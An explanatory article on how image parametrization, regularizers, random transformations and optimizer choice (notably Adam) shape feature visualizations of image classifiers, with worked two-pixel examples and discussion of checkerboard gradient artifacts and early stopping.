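# How Image Parametrization Shapes What Feature Visualizations Show

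## What a feature visualization is and what it means to parametrize an image

A feature visualization is an image optimized to make one chosen part of a neural network respond strongly. Researchers read the image as a picture of what that part detects. The technique is part of interpretability, the study of what trained networks compute internally. It suits networks that process photographs because people can look at their inputs directly.

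The program that makes a feature visualization adjusts a list of numbers, and a rule called the parametrization turns those numbers into an image. The numbers may be the colour values of pixels, the strengths and positions of overlapping waves, or the inputs of a second network that generates pictures. With the same network and target, two parametrizations can give pictures that a viewer would describe quite differently.

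### Image classifiers and their units

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a score for each class in a fixed list. The picture is represented by red, green and blue values for every pixel, so an image of 224 by 224 pixels is 150,528 numbers. A classifier trained on the usual version of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, produces 1,000 raw scores, called logits, one for each class, such as "bell pepper" or "school bus". The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one.

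The hidden layers lie between the network's input and output, and each computes new numbers from those of the layer before. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) pictures a hidden layer's output as a cube. Two axes give the position in the image, and the third gives the channel, meaning the detector that the layer runs at every position. Each cell holds an activation, the strength of one detector's response at one position. In GoogLeNet, the classifier behind many of the best-known visualizations, early layers respond to edges and later ones to more elaborate shapes and parts of objects, such as floppy ears. Training produced the floppy-ear detector without an engineer specifying it, so someone had to discover it afterwards.

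A visualization can target a single cell of the cube (a neuron), a whole channel, an output class, or a direction, which is a weighted combination of neurons. "Unit" refers to any of these.

### Activation maximization

*Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) traces the idea back to neuroscience. In the 1950s Hubel and Wiesel showed images to a cat while recording from its visual cortex and found a cell that fired for a bar of light at certain positions and angles. They had to try one image after another, but with an artificial network, researchers can use calculus to search for images that activate a neuron.

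Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, turned the search into an optimization problem, which they called activation maximization:

$$x^* = \arg\max_{\|x\| = \rho} h(\theta, x)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $\theta$ stands for the trained weights of the network, which stay fixed, and $h$ is the activation of the unit. The condition $\|x\| = \rho$ holds the overall magnitude of the image constant, so that the program cannot win simply by turning up the contrast. For a unit in the first layer the answer is known in advance: the unit computes a weighted sum of pixels, and the best image is proportional to the weights. Deeper units have no such formula, and the program has to climb towards an answer in small steps:

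1. Fill the image with random values. Erhan and colleagues drew each pixel independently from between 0 and 1.
2. Run the image through the network and read off the activation of the unit.
3. Compute the gradient of the activation with respect to the image: one number per pixel value, giving how fast the activation would change if that value rose slightly.
4. Change the image a little in the direction of the gradient, $x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon \, \partial a / \partial x_t$, where $a$ is the activation and $\epsilon$ the step size.
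5. Repeat until the activation stops rising or the program reaches a set number of steps.

Training a network uses the same machinery, except that training changes the weights and leaves the images alone.

In early work, Erhan and colleagues used small networks trained on 28-by-28-pixel handwritten digits and 12-by-12-pixel patches of natural images. They started the optimization from nine random images per unit, and most starts led to roughly the same pattern. They concluded that these units seemed to have one dominant peak, and that displaying the image at that peak characterized the unit well.

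The plain recipe stopped producing readable images when researchers applied it to large photograph classifiers. Nguyen and colleagues show its result for the "bell pepper" output of CaffeNet, an ImageNet classifier. The final image activates the unit strongly and the network classifies it as a bell pepper, but a person sees coloured static. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, found the same noise in GoogLeNet and could not remove it by tuning the step size. They connect it with adversarial examples, which are images with small, deliberate changes that make a network misclassify them. They also suspect that the architecture contributes, because many layers shrink their input by skipping or pooling positions. This leaves a checkerboard pattern in the gradient, which the program adds to the image at every step. Olah and colleagues do not claim to understand the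 noise fully.

### Five choices

Anyone who wants a readable image therefore has to add something to the bare recipe. If $p$ stands for the numbers that the program adjusts, the enlarged problem fits on one line:

$$\max_p \; \mathbb{E}_\tau\big[a(\tau(g(p)))\big] - \lambda R(g(p))$$

The objective is $a$, the parametrization is $g$, and the regularizer is $R$, with weight $\lambda$. The symbol $\tau$ is a random transformation of the image, and $\mathbb{E}_\tau$ is an average over such transformations. The remaining choice is the optimizer, the procedure that performs the maximization.

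**The objective** determines what the image shows. Raising a single neuron's activation shows what one detector responds to at one place, while raising a whole channel fills the image with copies of whatever the detector responds to. DeepDream, the technique behind the hallucinatory dog-faced pictures of 2015, raises an entire layer at once. For output classes, researchers disagree about whether to raise logits or probabilities. Olah and colleagues got better-looking images from logits. The usual explanation is that the program can raise a probability by suppressing the rival classes, though they also consider that the softmax may just be hard to optimize through. Nguyen and colleagues note that an image that raises only the "hartebeest" score will probably raise "impala" too, because the animals look alike, so it may not show what is specific to the hartebeest unit. Using probabilities restores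 that selectivity.

**The parametrization** determines which numbers the program adjusts and how they become an image. The numbers are usually pixel values, in which case $g$ does little or nothing. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* (2018) points out that any differentiable rule will work, because the gradient can pass back through the image to the numbers that produced it. Its examples include Fourier coefficients, a small network that maps each position to a colour, and the texture of a three-dimensional object that the program views from random angles. The article gives four ways the choice can affect the result: it can make the optimization easier, change which of many local maxima it reaches, exclude some images altogether, or make the program optimize a different kind of object, such as that texture. A parametrization can therefore change the result even if it can still produce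 every image.

The tutorial for *Lucid*, the software library that Olah and colleagues published with their article, compares two parametrizations on one GoogLeNet channel. Optimizing pixel values for 512 steps reached a score of 809. Optimizing Fourier coefficients for the same number of steps, with colour axes chosen to be statistically uncorrelated, reached 1,191. These are single runs, but pixels can express any image that Fourier coefficients can, so the pixel run stopped well short of the highest score a pixel image can reach.

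**The regularizer** subtracts a penalty for unwanted kinds of images. A common penalty is total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels and so favours smooth images. Blurring the image slightly at every step has a similar effect. Both methods remove some real detail along with the noise, because edges and noise both consist of abrupt changes.

**Random transformations** limit how much a pattern can depend on its exact position, size and angle. Before each step, the program shifts, scales or rotates the image at random. A speckle that works only when it lines up exactly with the network's grid loses its effect after a shift of a pixel or two, but an ear is still recognizable. This is called transformation robustness, and Olah and colleagues found small amounts of it very effective. It also lowers the activation. For another GoogLeNet channel, the *Lucid* tutorial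 reports a score of 2,420 with no transformations, 1,853 with a jitter of 2 pixels, and 1,196 with strong jitter, scaling and rotation combined. A high score is thus a poor guide to whether an image is worth looking at, since the image made without transformations scored highest but was the noisiest.

**The optimizer** controls the size of each step, how past gradients affect the next one, and when to stop. Olah and colleagues used settings that became a common starting point. They ran 2,560 steps of Adam, an algorithm that adapts the step size separately for every number, at a learning rate of 0.05 on Fourier coefficients with decorrelated colour. At each step they jittered the image by up to 16 pixels, scaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and jittered it again by up to 8 pixels. They report that results seem to keep improving as the number of steps grows exponentially, so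 the optimization is probably unfinished even after 2,560 steps, and a published image usually comes from a run that was stopped while it could still improve.

These choices are less separate than they look in the formula. Blurring the image at each step is regularization, and it erases fine detail however strongly the unit responds to it. Blurring the gradient instead, which changes about one line of code, makes fine detail grow more slowly, but the detail can still form if the gradient keeps pointing toward it. Olah and colleagues show that blurring the gradient is equivalent to changing the parametrization.

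### Why synthesize images at all

A much simpler way to study a unit is to run a large collection of photographs through the network and look at the ones that activate the unit most. These dataset examples are real pictures, so they contain no optimizer noise. They also show the variety of images that activate the unit, and a researcher can inspect weak responses as well as the strongest.

Photographs that strongly activate a unit are hard to interpret because each contains many things at once. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to a picture of a bird on a branch. One cannot tell from the picture whether the unit is responding to the bird or the branch. Erhan and colleagues had already raised this problem in 2009, along with the question of how many top examples to keep and how to combine them. Olah and colleagues' main reason for optimizing images is that it separates,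 they argue, what causes a unit to respond from what merely accompanies the causes. If the unit responds only to the bird, optimizing an image for that response does not favor adding a branch.

The argument is sound as far as it goes, but one of their own examples shows how a single optimized image can mislead. For one GoogLeNet channel, the image showed eyes and downward-curving edges, and a viewer might have concluded that the channel detects the tops of dogs' heads. They then optimized several images together, adding a term to the objective that rewarded differences between them. Some of these images had no eyes and one had upward-curving edges, but they all had fur texture, suggesting that the channel detects fur. Dataset examples broadly confirmed this, and included a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur.

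The word "cause" is also ambiguous. The static that activates the bell pepper unit does cause the activation, and a complete list of inputs that can drive the unit would include it. Optimization without constraints searches for any input that could activate the unit. But most people who look at feature visualizations want to know what activates a unit in practice, such as on photographs, and the static is useless for that.

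### From no constraint to real photographs

Olah and colleagues arrange the methods along a spectrum, according to how strongly each one constrains the image. The spectrum runs from unregularized optimization, which yields adversarial noise, through penalties on high frequencies, transformation robustness, and learned priors, to dataset examples. Learned priors are models of real images, such as trained generators, that keep the optimization close to realistic pictures. Stronger constraints make the images more realistic and more relevant to the network's ordinary use, but they also let in misleading correlations. For example, a generator that has seen mostly birds on branches may well add a branch to an image of a bird.

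A stronger constraint makes the picture easier to interpret but makes its content harder to attribute to the network. Olah and colleagues make this point about learned priors, which give the most photorealistic results but may leave it unclear what came from the network and what came from the prior.

*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows that even a simple smoothness penalty acts as a prior. Maximizing $a(x) - \lambda R(x)$ gives the same image as finding the peak of a probability density proportional to $\exp(a(x) - \lambda R(x))$. The factor $\exp(-\lambda R(x))$ encodes an assumption about which images are likely before the unit's activation is taken into account. With total variation, the assumption is that images are smooth, so the output reflects both this assumption and what the unit detects. Zhou and colleagues add that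 a peak can be quite unlike the typical members of a distribution. For example, if a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of a thousand tosses is all heads, but that sequence will almost certainly never occur.

It is unclear where parametrization belongs on the spectrum. Olah and colleagues use Fourier coefficients with decorrelated colour, and they find it hard to tell whether this choice only speeds up optimization or also steers it towards a different kind of image. Without it, the image keeps improving slowly as optimization continues, which suggests that the choice only adds speed. But with every regularizer switched off, changing the parametrization still seems to reduce high-frequency patterns.

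Researchers have not converged on one method in practice either. In *SALVE*, Flovik (2025) visualized the features of a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to represent a layer's activations using only a few active features at a time. He optimized pixels directly, penalized total variation and large pixel values, and applied random transformations at each step. Also in December 2025, Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025) visualized sparse-autoencoder features in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, but they optimized only the phase of each Fourier component, which sets the position of its waves, and held the amplitudes fixed. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) searches the compressed internal code of an image generator and still applies jitter, rotation, scaling and a total variation penalty there.

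## Why one objective gives different images in different coordinates

A gradient step on an image's pixel values changes the image differently from a gradient step on its Fourier coefficients. The steps differ even though pixels and coefficients can describe exactly the same images, and the network's response to an image does not depend on how a program stores it.

### From a step in the parameters to a step in the image

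The image is $x = g(\theta)$, where $\theta$ now stands for the numbers that the program adjusts, which the previous section called $p$. The notation now omits the network's fixed weights. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ of the Jacobian $J$ is the rate at which pixel value $i$ changes as parameter $j$ increases.

By the chain rule, the gradient of the activation with respect to the parameters is $J^\top \nabla_x a$, where $\nabla_x a$ is the ordinary pixel gradient. A step of gradient ascent with small step size $\epsilon$ therefore changes the parameters by

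$$\Delta\theta = \epsilon\, J^\top \nabla_x a,$$

and the image moves by $J$ times that amount:

$$\Delta x \approx J\,\Delta\theta = \epsilon\, J J^\top \nabla_x a.$$

The pixel gradient depends only on the network, the objective and the current image, while $JJ^\top$ depends only on the parametrization. When the parameters are the pixels themselves, $J$ is the identity and the step follows the pixel gradient. Otherwise, $JJ^\top$ first rescales and mixes the gradient's components, which is called preconditioning. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Reparametrized Models* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) derives the same equation, in the limit of infinitely small steps, for reparametrized model weights.

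Multiplying the gradient by $JJ^\top$ never turns an ascent direction into a descent direction, because the activation changes along the new direction at the rate $\nabla_x a^\top JJ^\top \nabla_x a = \|J^\top \nabla_x a\|^2$, which is zero or positive. Parametrizations therefore differ only in which ascent direction they follow.

For a linear rule $x = A\theta$, the preconditioner is $AA^\top$ for every image, and the formula is exact. For a curved rule, the preconditioner varies with the image. Many programs pass each parameter through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that keeps colour values between 0 and 1. Its slope at output value $x$ is $x(1-x)$, and the preconditioner uses the square of that slope, so given equal pixel gradients, a pixel at 0.95 moves about 28 times more slowly than one at 0.5.

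The formula also shows why blurring the gradient is equivalent to changing the parametrization. Two Gaussian blurs in a row make one wider Gaussian blur, so if $A$ is a narrow blur, $AA^\top$ is a wider one. Blurring the gradient with $AA^\top$ at each step therefore has the same effect as plain gradient ascent on a hidden, sharper image that the program blurs with $A$ before passing it to the network. Fine detail forms slowly because the hidden image needs a lot of it before much remains after the blur.

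### An example with two pixels

If an image has two grey pixels and the objective's gradient with respect to them is $(1.0, -0.6)$, plain ascent with a step size of 1 brightens the first pixel by 1.0 and darkens the second by 0.6.

We can also describe the same image by a sum coordinate $(x_1 + x_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and a difference coordinate $(x_1 - x_2)/\sqrt{2}$. Dividing by $\sqrt{2}$ keeps distances between images unchanged. In these coordinates the gradient is about $(0.28, 1.13)$, so contrast between the pixels raises the activation much faster than overall brightness does.

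Next, scale the coordinates, so that one unit of the first parameter moves the sum by 3 and one unit of the second moves the difference by 0.5. Each scale counts twice, once when the gradient passes back to the parameters and once when the new parameters pass forward to the image. The sum component grows by a factor of 9 and the difference component shrinks to a quarter, giving about $(2.55, 0.28)$. In pixels:

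$$AA^\top \begin{pmatrix} 1.0 \\ -0.6 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 4.625 & 4.375 \\ 4.375 & 4.625 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1.0 \\ -0.6 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2.0 \\ 1.6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The plain step brightens the first pixel and darkens the second, but the scaled step brightens both. The activation still rises, because the gain at the first pixel (2.0) exceeds the loss at the second (0.96). However, it rises by only 0.41 per unit of distance moved in pixel space, compared with 1.17 for the plain step. Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to have similar brightness, so this scaling makes early steps look more like photographs. Scaling Fourier coefficients has the same effect across all spatial frequencies, and decorrelating colour has it across colour axes.

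These differences all come from the scaling. If $A$ only rotates the axes, $AA^\top$ is the identity, and plain gradient ascent takes the same step as in the original coordinates.

### Adam depends on the axes

Most feature visualizations use Adam, which, unlike plain gradient ascent, is affected by rotating the coordinates. For each coordinate, Adam (Kingma and Ba, 2014) keeps a running average of the gradient and another of the squared gradient. It moves the coordinate by the step size times the ratio of the first average to the square root of the second. On the first step, after a correction for starting the averages at zero, this ratio is the gradient divided by its absolute value, which is $+1$ or $-1$, so every coordinate moves equally far, however large or small its gradient.

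In pixel coordinates, Adam's first step is $(1, -1)$. In sum and difference coordinates, both gradients are positive, so the step is $(1, 1)$, which is $(1.41, 0)$ in pixels and leaves the second pixel unchanged.

| Coordinates | Image step, plain ascent | Image step, Adam's first step |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | (1.0, −0.6) | (1, −1) |
| Sum and difference | (1.0, −0.6) | (1.41, 0) |
| Sum and difference, scaled by 3 and 0.5 | (2.0, 1.6) | (2.47, 1.77) |

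The bottom row shows that scaling the coordinates still has an effect under Adam, even though Kingma and Ba describe Adam as invariant to diagonal rescaling of the gradients. Adam cancels the scale in the gradient, but the scale still applies when the parameters are mapped to the image, so a unit step in the first parameter moves the image six times as far as a unit step in the second. The imbalance is 6 to 1 under Adam and 36 to 1 under plain ascent.

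In later steps, the ratio stays near $\pm 1$ for coordinates where the gradient keeps its sign and drops towards zero where the gradient fluctuates. Random shifts and rotations of the image make the gradient fluctuate, so Adam takes smaller steps along coordinates where these transformations keep reversing the gradient's sign. The parametrization affects which coordinates these are.

*Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues, 2024) proves that rotating a problem rotates the path of gradient descent. The same is not true of Adam, which the paper attributes to Adam's element-by-element division. *Mitigating Staleness in Asynchronous Pipeline Parallelism via Basis Rotation* (2026) derives that running Adam in rotated coordinates is equivalent to rotating the gradient, taking Adam's coordinate-wise step and rotating the result back. When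 Maes and colleagues applied random rotations to all the weights of a network during training, a small GPT-2 language model trained 16% more slowly and an image transformer 96% more slowly, while ResNet-50, a convolutional classifier, barely changed. GPT-2 trained faster when the rotations were computed from the gradients.

The choice of coordinates can also change which solution an optimizer reaches, not just how fast it gets there. In *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?*, DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett (2025) trained a two-layer network to separate two classes of points in the plane. Adam learned a curved boundary close to the best possible one. After they rotated the data by less than 6 degrees, Adam learned a straight boundary that was worse than the one gradient descent found.

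In *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, Singh (2026) found that smaller steps did not remove the difference between Adam and gradient descent. The experiments fitted matrices to four hyperspectral scenes, which are images with many wavelengths per pixel. As the step size fell, the gap between the two methods' solutions stopped shrinking, and it stayed hundreds to thousands of times larger than the gap between two gradient-descent runs with different step sizes.

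All three studies fit model parameters to data, so applying their results to feature visualization requires an inference. *Feature Visualization* provides the closest direct evidence by comparing the steepest directions under different measures of distance. If distance means the largest change to any single pixel value, the steepest direction is the sign of the gradient, which is Adam's first step in pixel coordinates. Olah and colleagues found that this direction contains more high-frequency pattern than the ordinary gradient, while the steepest direction in decorrelated coordinates contains less. Adam on raw pixels therefore probably adds some noise of its own, at least early on. Switching from pixels to scaled Fourier coefficients while using Adam changes both the scales and the axes along which Adam evens out its steps.

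### Four effects of a parametrization

The four effects that *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* lists work in different ways.

**Easier optimization.** Suppose the objective is a single smooth hill with curvature 100 in one direction and 1 in another. Plain gradient ascent diverges along the sharp direction if the step size exceeds 0.02. With a step size of 0.01, it reaches the top along the sharp direction in one step, but along the gentle direction each step covers only 1% of the remaining distance, so getting 99% of the way takes about 460 steps. Rescaling the gentle coordinate so that one new unit equals 10 old ones makes both curvatures 100, and ascent then reaches the same summit in a single step. On a hill with one maximum, an invertible change of coordinates changes only how long a successful run takes.

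The article's practical example is style transfer, which repaints one picture in the style of another. The technique had worked well almost only with the VGG family of networks. Optimizing scaled Fourier coefficients gave appealing results on a different architecture, where style transfer had otherwise failed. The implementation also transformed the image at random, which not all style-transfer programs do, but the article presents the parametrization as the only difference in its own comparison.

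**Altered basins of attraction.** Objectives in deep networks have many local optima. The basin of attraction of an optimum is the set of starting points from which the optimizer reaches it, and a new parametrization can move the borders between basins. The article used this to align a series of images that shifts gradually from one neuron to another. When the frames were optimized separately, the eyes appeared in different places. Adding one shared, usually low-resolution image to the parameters of every frame made the frames more likely to line up.

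The article's toy version minimizes $L(z) = (z^2 - 1)^2$ for two variables, $x$ and $y$. Each can settle at $1$ or $-1$, so there are four solutions. If the variables are independent, a random start is as likely to give opposite signs as equal ones. Now write $x = u + s$ and $y = v + s$, with a shared parameter $s$. The preconditioner becomes

$$JJ^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix},$$

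so whatever pushes $x$ also pushes $y$ half as hard. Start at $x = 0.5$ and $y = -0.1$. The downhill force, $4z(1 - z^2)$, is 1.5 on $x$ and about $-0.4$ on $y$. Optimized separately, $y$ slides down to $-1$. With the shared parameter, $y$ starts to move at $1.5 - 2 \times 0.4 \approx 0.7$, crosses zero and joins $x$ at $1$. All four solutions still exist, and none is better or worse than before. The starting point now lies in a different basin.

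**Added constraints.** Some parametrizations cannot produce every image. If both pixels in the earlier example must take the same value, the gradient $(1.0, -0.6)$ yields a step of $(0.4, 0.4)$, and no number of steps will produce a contrast. This is equivalent to scaling the difference coordinate by zero instead of by 0.5, which only slowed the contrast. The size of the article's position-to-colour network limits how much detail the image can hold.

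A parametrization can also create points where optimization gets stuck. Levin, Kileel and Boumal (2022), in *The effect of smooth parametrizations on nonconvex optimization landscapes*, show that every local optimum of the original problem remains one in the new coordinates, but that the new coordinates can add false ones. They prove that no objective gains false optima if and only if the map from parameters to images is "open", meaning that small changes to the parameters reach all the allowed images close to the current one. Smoothly invertible maps are always open. Plain gradient ascent can still stall with an open map. For example, if each pixel's brightness is the square of a parameter, the slope of the square is zero at zero, so a black pixel stays black however strongly the network would respond to a brighter one.

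The parameters can also describe more than a single image. In one of the article's examples, each pixel has an opacity as well as a colour, and the program lays the result over a new random background at every step. With the original objective, the optimization makes everything opaque, because the network then always receives its ideal input. To prevent this, the article multiplies the objective by one minus the average opacity. Regions with little influence on the unit then tend to turn transparent, which an ordinary image cannot show. This effect depends on both the parametrization and the changed objective.

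### Speed-up or selection

Regularizers, constraints and preconditioners can all produce a smoother image. A regularizer changes the objective, so a different image scores best. A constraint removes images from the search. An invertible preconditioner keeps every image available with the same score and changes only the path the optimizer takes. Olah and colleagues left open whether that path also affects the final image.

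Olah and colleagues' two observations don't show whether the preconditioner changes which solution the run reaches or only how fast it gets there. The slow improvement without the preconditioner shows only that the run had not finished, not where it would have ended. The drop in high-frequency patterns with the other regularizers off could mean that the preconditioner selects among solutions, but it could also mean that those patterns had not had time to develop, since this preconditioner slows down high frequencies. Olah and colleagues also warn that the choice of settings makes a fair comparison hard.

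Later theory suggests that the two explanations are less opposed than they seem, because people stop the optimizer early. Suppose the objective is a hill with curvature 1 in every direction, and we use the two-pixel scaling from before with a step size of 0.01. After $k$ steps, plain ascent has covered a fraction $1 - (1 - 0.01 \times 9)^k$ of the distance to the summit along the sum coordinate, which is shared brightness, and $1 - (1 - 0.01 \times 0.25)^k$ along the difference, which is contrast. At 50 steps, these fractions are 99% for brightness and 12% for contrast. At 1,000 steps, contrast has reached 92%. Stopping at 50 steps therefore gives a smooth image, even though the optimizer would eventually reach the true optimum if it kept running.

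For a quadratic objective, stopping after $k$ preconditioned steps gives the same answer as fully solving the problem with an added penalty for distance from the starting point, an older result that Grant, Finn and colleagues (2018) use in *Recasting Gradient-Based Meta-Learning as Hierarchical Bayes*. The penalty corresponds to a Gaussian prior centred on the starting point, whose width in each direction depends on the curvature, the preconditioner and the step count. In the two-pixel case at 50 steps, the implied prior has a variance of about 111 for the sum and 0.13 for the difference. In an unfinished run on a quadratic objective, a difference in speed is therefore a regularizer, and it weakens as the run continues.

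Researchers disagree about how far this extends beyond quadratic hills. Grant and colleagues interpret an early stop in a nonlinear model as the peak of some implicit distribution, but don't give its form. *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* (2026) raises three objections to applying the argument to a network trained on formal languages: the exact result assumes linear regression, the implied prior need not be the intended one, and it is unclear how a fixed number of passes through the data could give the right balance between fit and closeness to the start. All three also apply to an image whose optimization was stopped after 2,560 steps. However, *Grokking through the Lens of Minimum-Norm Interpolation* (2026) reports simulations of linear regression in which each weight is a difference of two products of parameters.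 Stopping gradient descent at a given training error gave nearly the same accuracy as solving an explicitly penalized problem with that training error. So the correspondence can hold under a nonlinear parametrization, at least when the underlying model is linear.

With images, the clearest demonstration comes from restoration. Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky (2017), in *Deep Image Prior*, parametrized a picture as the output of an untrained convolutional network and adjusted about two million weights until the output matched a target. The network could fit almost anything, but it fitted a photograph much faster than white noise or the same photograph with its pixels scrambled. When the target was a picture damaged by JPEG compression, the output had most of the content without the blocky artifacts after 2,400 steps, but by 50,000 steps it had the artifacts too. Chakrabarty and Maji (2019),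 in *The Spectral Bias of the Deep Image Prior*, found that such networks fit low frequencies first, so stopping early acts as a low-pass filter.

Choosing when to stop remains a practical problem for deep image prior. In *A Principled Self-Referenced Early Stopping Approach for Deep Image Prior*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) still call early stopping essential, and show that two independently noisy copies of the same picture are enough to choose a nearly optimal stopping point. Feature visualization has neither a second copy nor a true picture of the unit to check the run against, and the usual criterion is that the image looks good.

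The parametrization can also affect which image results when a run does finish. Suppose the activation is highest wherever $x_1 + 2x_2 = 5$, so that many images are equally good. From a black start, plain ascent ends at $(1, 2)$. If one unit of the first parameter moves the first pixel by 3, ascent ends at about $(3.46, 0.77)$. Both images maximize the activation, but the second pixel is brighter in one and the first is brighter in the other, and running longer will not change this. Li and colleagues prove a more general result for models that are linear in $x$. For a class of parametrizations that includes this one, if gradient descent with tiny steps reaches a perfect fit, it reaches the one that minimizes a convex function determined by the parametrization and the starting point, not by the data. With plain coordinates, this is the solution closest to the start. Li and colleagues also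 prove that their description fails in general for matrices written as products of smaller ones, and a deep classifier is not linear in its input. The theorem shows that a preconditioner can select among solutions, but not how strongly it affects the selection in GoogLeNet.

The starting image matters in all of these results. It usually made little difference in Erhan and colleagues' small networks, but Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) warn in their textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* that visualizations depend heavily on it. Changing the parametrization usually changes the starting image too. If a program fills $\theta$ with independent random numbers of equal variance, the starting image has correlations proportional to $AA^\top$, the same matrix that preconditions the steps. In the two-pixel example, the sum would start with six times the spread of the difference, so the pixels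 would tend to agree before the first step. If both parametrizations are invertible, an experimenter can remove this difference by converting the same starting image into each set of coordinates. If one parametrization cannot produce that image, its run must start from a different one.

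## Optimizing pixels directly

When a program adjusts pixel values directly, any pattern in the network's gradient goes straight into the image. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) reports that these images tend to accumulate extreme pixel values, structured high-frequency patterns, and copies of common motifs that never join into a whole. Running the optimization long enough also brings out some of what the unit detects in photographs, but *Feature Visualization* reports that the fine patterns still dominate.

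### Where the noise comes from

Part of the noise arises because convolutional layers can cover some pixels more often than others. A convolution applies one small window of weights all over the image, and its stride is the distance the window moves each time. Suppose the window is three pixels wide and the stride is two. The windows then cover pixels 1 to 3, 3 to 5, 5 to 7 and so on, so pixel 3 lies in two windows and pixel 4 in only one. The gradient at a pixel is the sum of the gradients passed back through every window that contains it. If every window passes back the same amount, every second pixel gets twice the gradient of its neighbours. In two dimensions these factors multiply, which produces a checkerboard pattern where some pixels get four times as much gradient as others.

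In *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016) traced this pattern in networks that generate images and pointed out that computing the gradient of an ordinary convolution involves the same operation. Windows overlap evenly if their width is a multiple of the stride, but unequal weights within them can still produce a similar pattern. Stacked layers often compound the problem at several scales. The gradient also contains less regular noise, which Odena and colleagues attribute to max pooling. A max-pooling layer keeps only the largest value in each window, so the gradient passes back only to the position that value came from.

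Two of their tests support the explanation. In DeepDream, applying the network at the same position on every step produced severe artifacts, and shifting the position each time reduced them. They also trained image generators against a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell generated images from real ones. When the discriminator's first layer had a stride of two, the generated images had a strong pattern that repeated every two pixels, but the pattern was very mild when that layer was an ordinary convolution.

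The learned weights may also contribute to the fine patterns. Yosinski and colleagues compared first-layer edge filters in four trained networks and found an average activation of 90 for the five with the lowest frequencies and 5.4 for the five with the highest. A second-layer unit that combines both kinds may therefore need larger weights on the high-frequency filters. The backward pass multiplies by the same weights, so fine patterns would receive a disproportionately large part of the gradient. Yosinski and colleagues offer this only as a tentative hypothesis.

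Pixel ascent can also produce adversarial examples. The 2019 survey by Nguyen and colleagues describes how it can turn a photograph of a school bus into a picture that still looks like the bus but that the network labels "ostrich". A common explanation is that networks respond almost linearly to small changes. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the activation has a slope of 0.01 or −0.01 with respect to each of the 150,528 values in an image, then changing every value by 0.01 in the direction that increases the activation raises it by about 15. Changes of the same size with random signs typically move it by about 0.04. The signs that increase the activation need not form any shape, so the sum of many such steps can look like static. Odena and colleagues suggest that uneven gradients might make networks still more vulnerable, because small changes to a few pixels would have a large effect,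 but they did not test this.

### Penalties, blurs and filters

Many remedies alternate a gradient step with a function $r$ that makes the image slightly more regular:

$$x \leftarrow r\big(x + \epsilon \nabla_x a\big)$$

L2 decay sets $r(x) = (1-\gamma)x$, where $x$ is the image minus the average training image. It stops a few extreme pixels from dominating. If the gradient at a pixel stayed at a constant value $g$, the pixel would level off at about $\epsilon g/\gamma$, where $\epsilon$ is the step size. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014) used $\gamma = 0.001$, so the limit is about 1,000 times the change made in one step. This limit is proportional to the step size, so smaller steps with the same decay regularize the image more heavily. Decay shrinks coarse and fine patterns equally, so it is poorly suited to removing high-frequency noise. It also fails to make colours realistic,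 as *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2016) points out, and too much of it makes the optimization fail.

Total variation targets the noise directly. Flovik uses the standard formula, summed over colour channels:

$$TV(x) = \sum_{i,j} \sqrt{(x_{i+1,j} - x_{i,j})^2 + (x_{i,j+1} - x_{i,j})^2}$$

Under total variation, a rise in brightness from 0 to 1 along a row adds 1 to the penalty, whether it happens between two neighbouring pixels or gradually over ten. A penalty on squared differences would add 1 for the sharp edge and 0.1 for the gradual one, and so would favour blur. A lone bright speckle adds 2 under total variation, because brightness rises and then falls. Total variation therefore suppresses speckle without preferring soft edges to sharp ones, though it still penalises every edge. *Understanding Regularization to Visualize Convolutional Neural Networks*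 (Baust, Ludwig and colleagues, 2018) explains that its gradient is undefined wherever the image is flat, so programs need an approximation or a special solver. Nguyen and colleagues (2016) ran 100 smoothing iterations after every gradient step. Total variation alone gave results as good as total variation with jitter.

The two ways of blurring, which earlier sections distinguished, are

$$x \leftarrow G * (x + \epsilon \nabla_x a) \qquad \text{and} \qquad x \leftarrow x + \epsilon\, G * \nabla_x a,$$

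where $G *$ is a Gaussian blur. The first blurs everything that earlier steps drew as well as the new contribution, and so acts like a penalty on squared differences.

A blur with a standard deviation of one pixel leaves 95% of a wave 20 pixels long but only 0.7% of stripes one pixel wide. Suppose that, without blurring, each step would add the same amount to both patterns. If the program blurs the image at every step, the long wave levels off at about 20 times that amount, and the stripes never exceed 0.7% of it. If the program blurs the gradient instead, both patterns keep growing. After 2,560 steps, the stripes reach 18 times that amount, almost the long wave's limit under image blurring.

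Baust and colleagues compared the two methods on the "king crab" output of VGG19, an ImageNet classifier. Blurring the gradient produced only fine details. Blurring the image, with or without blurring the gradient, also produced coarse structure, including what appear to be people in the background holding the crab. ImageNet's king crab photographs often include such people. A blur contains no information about people, so if they are people, they reflect something the network learned from its training photographs that blurring the gradient alone did not show.

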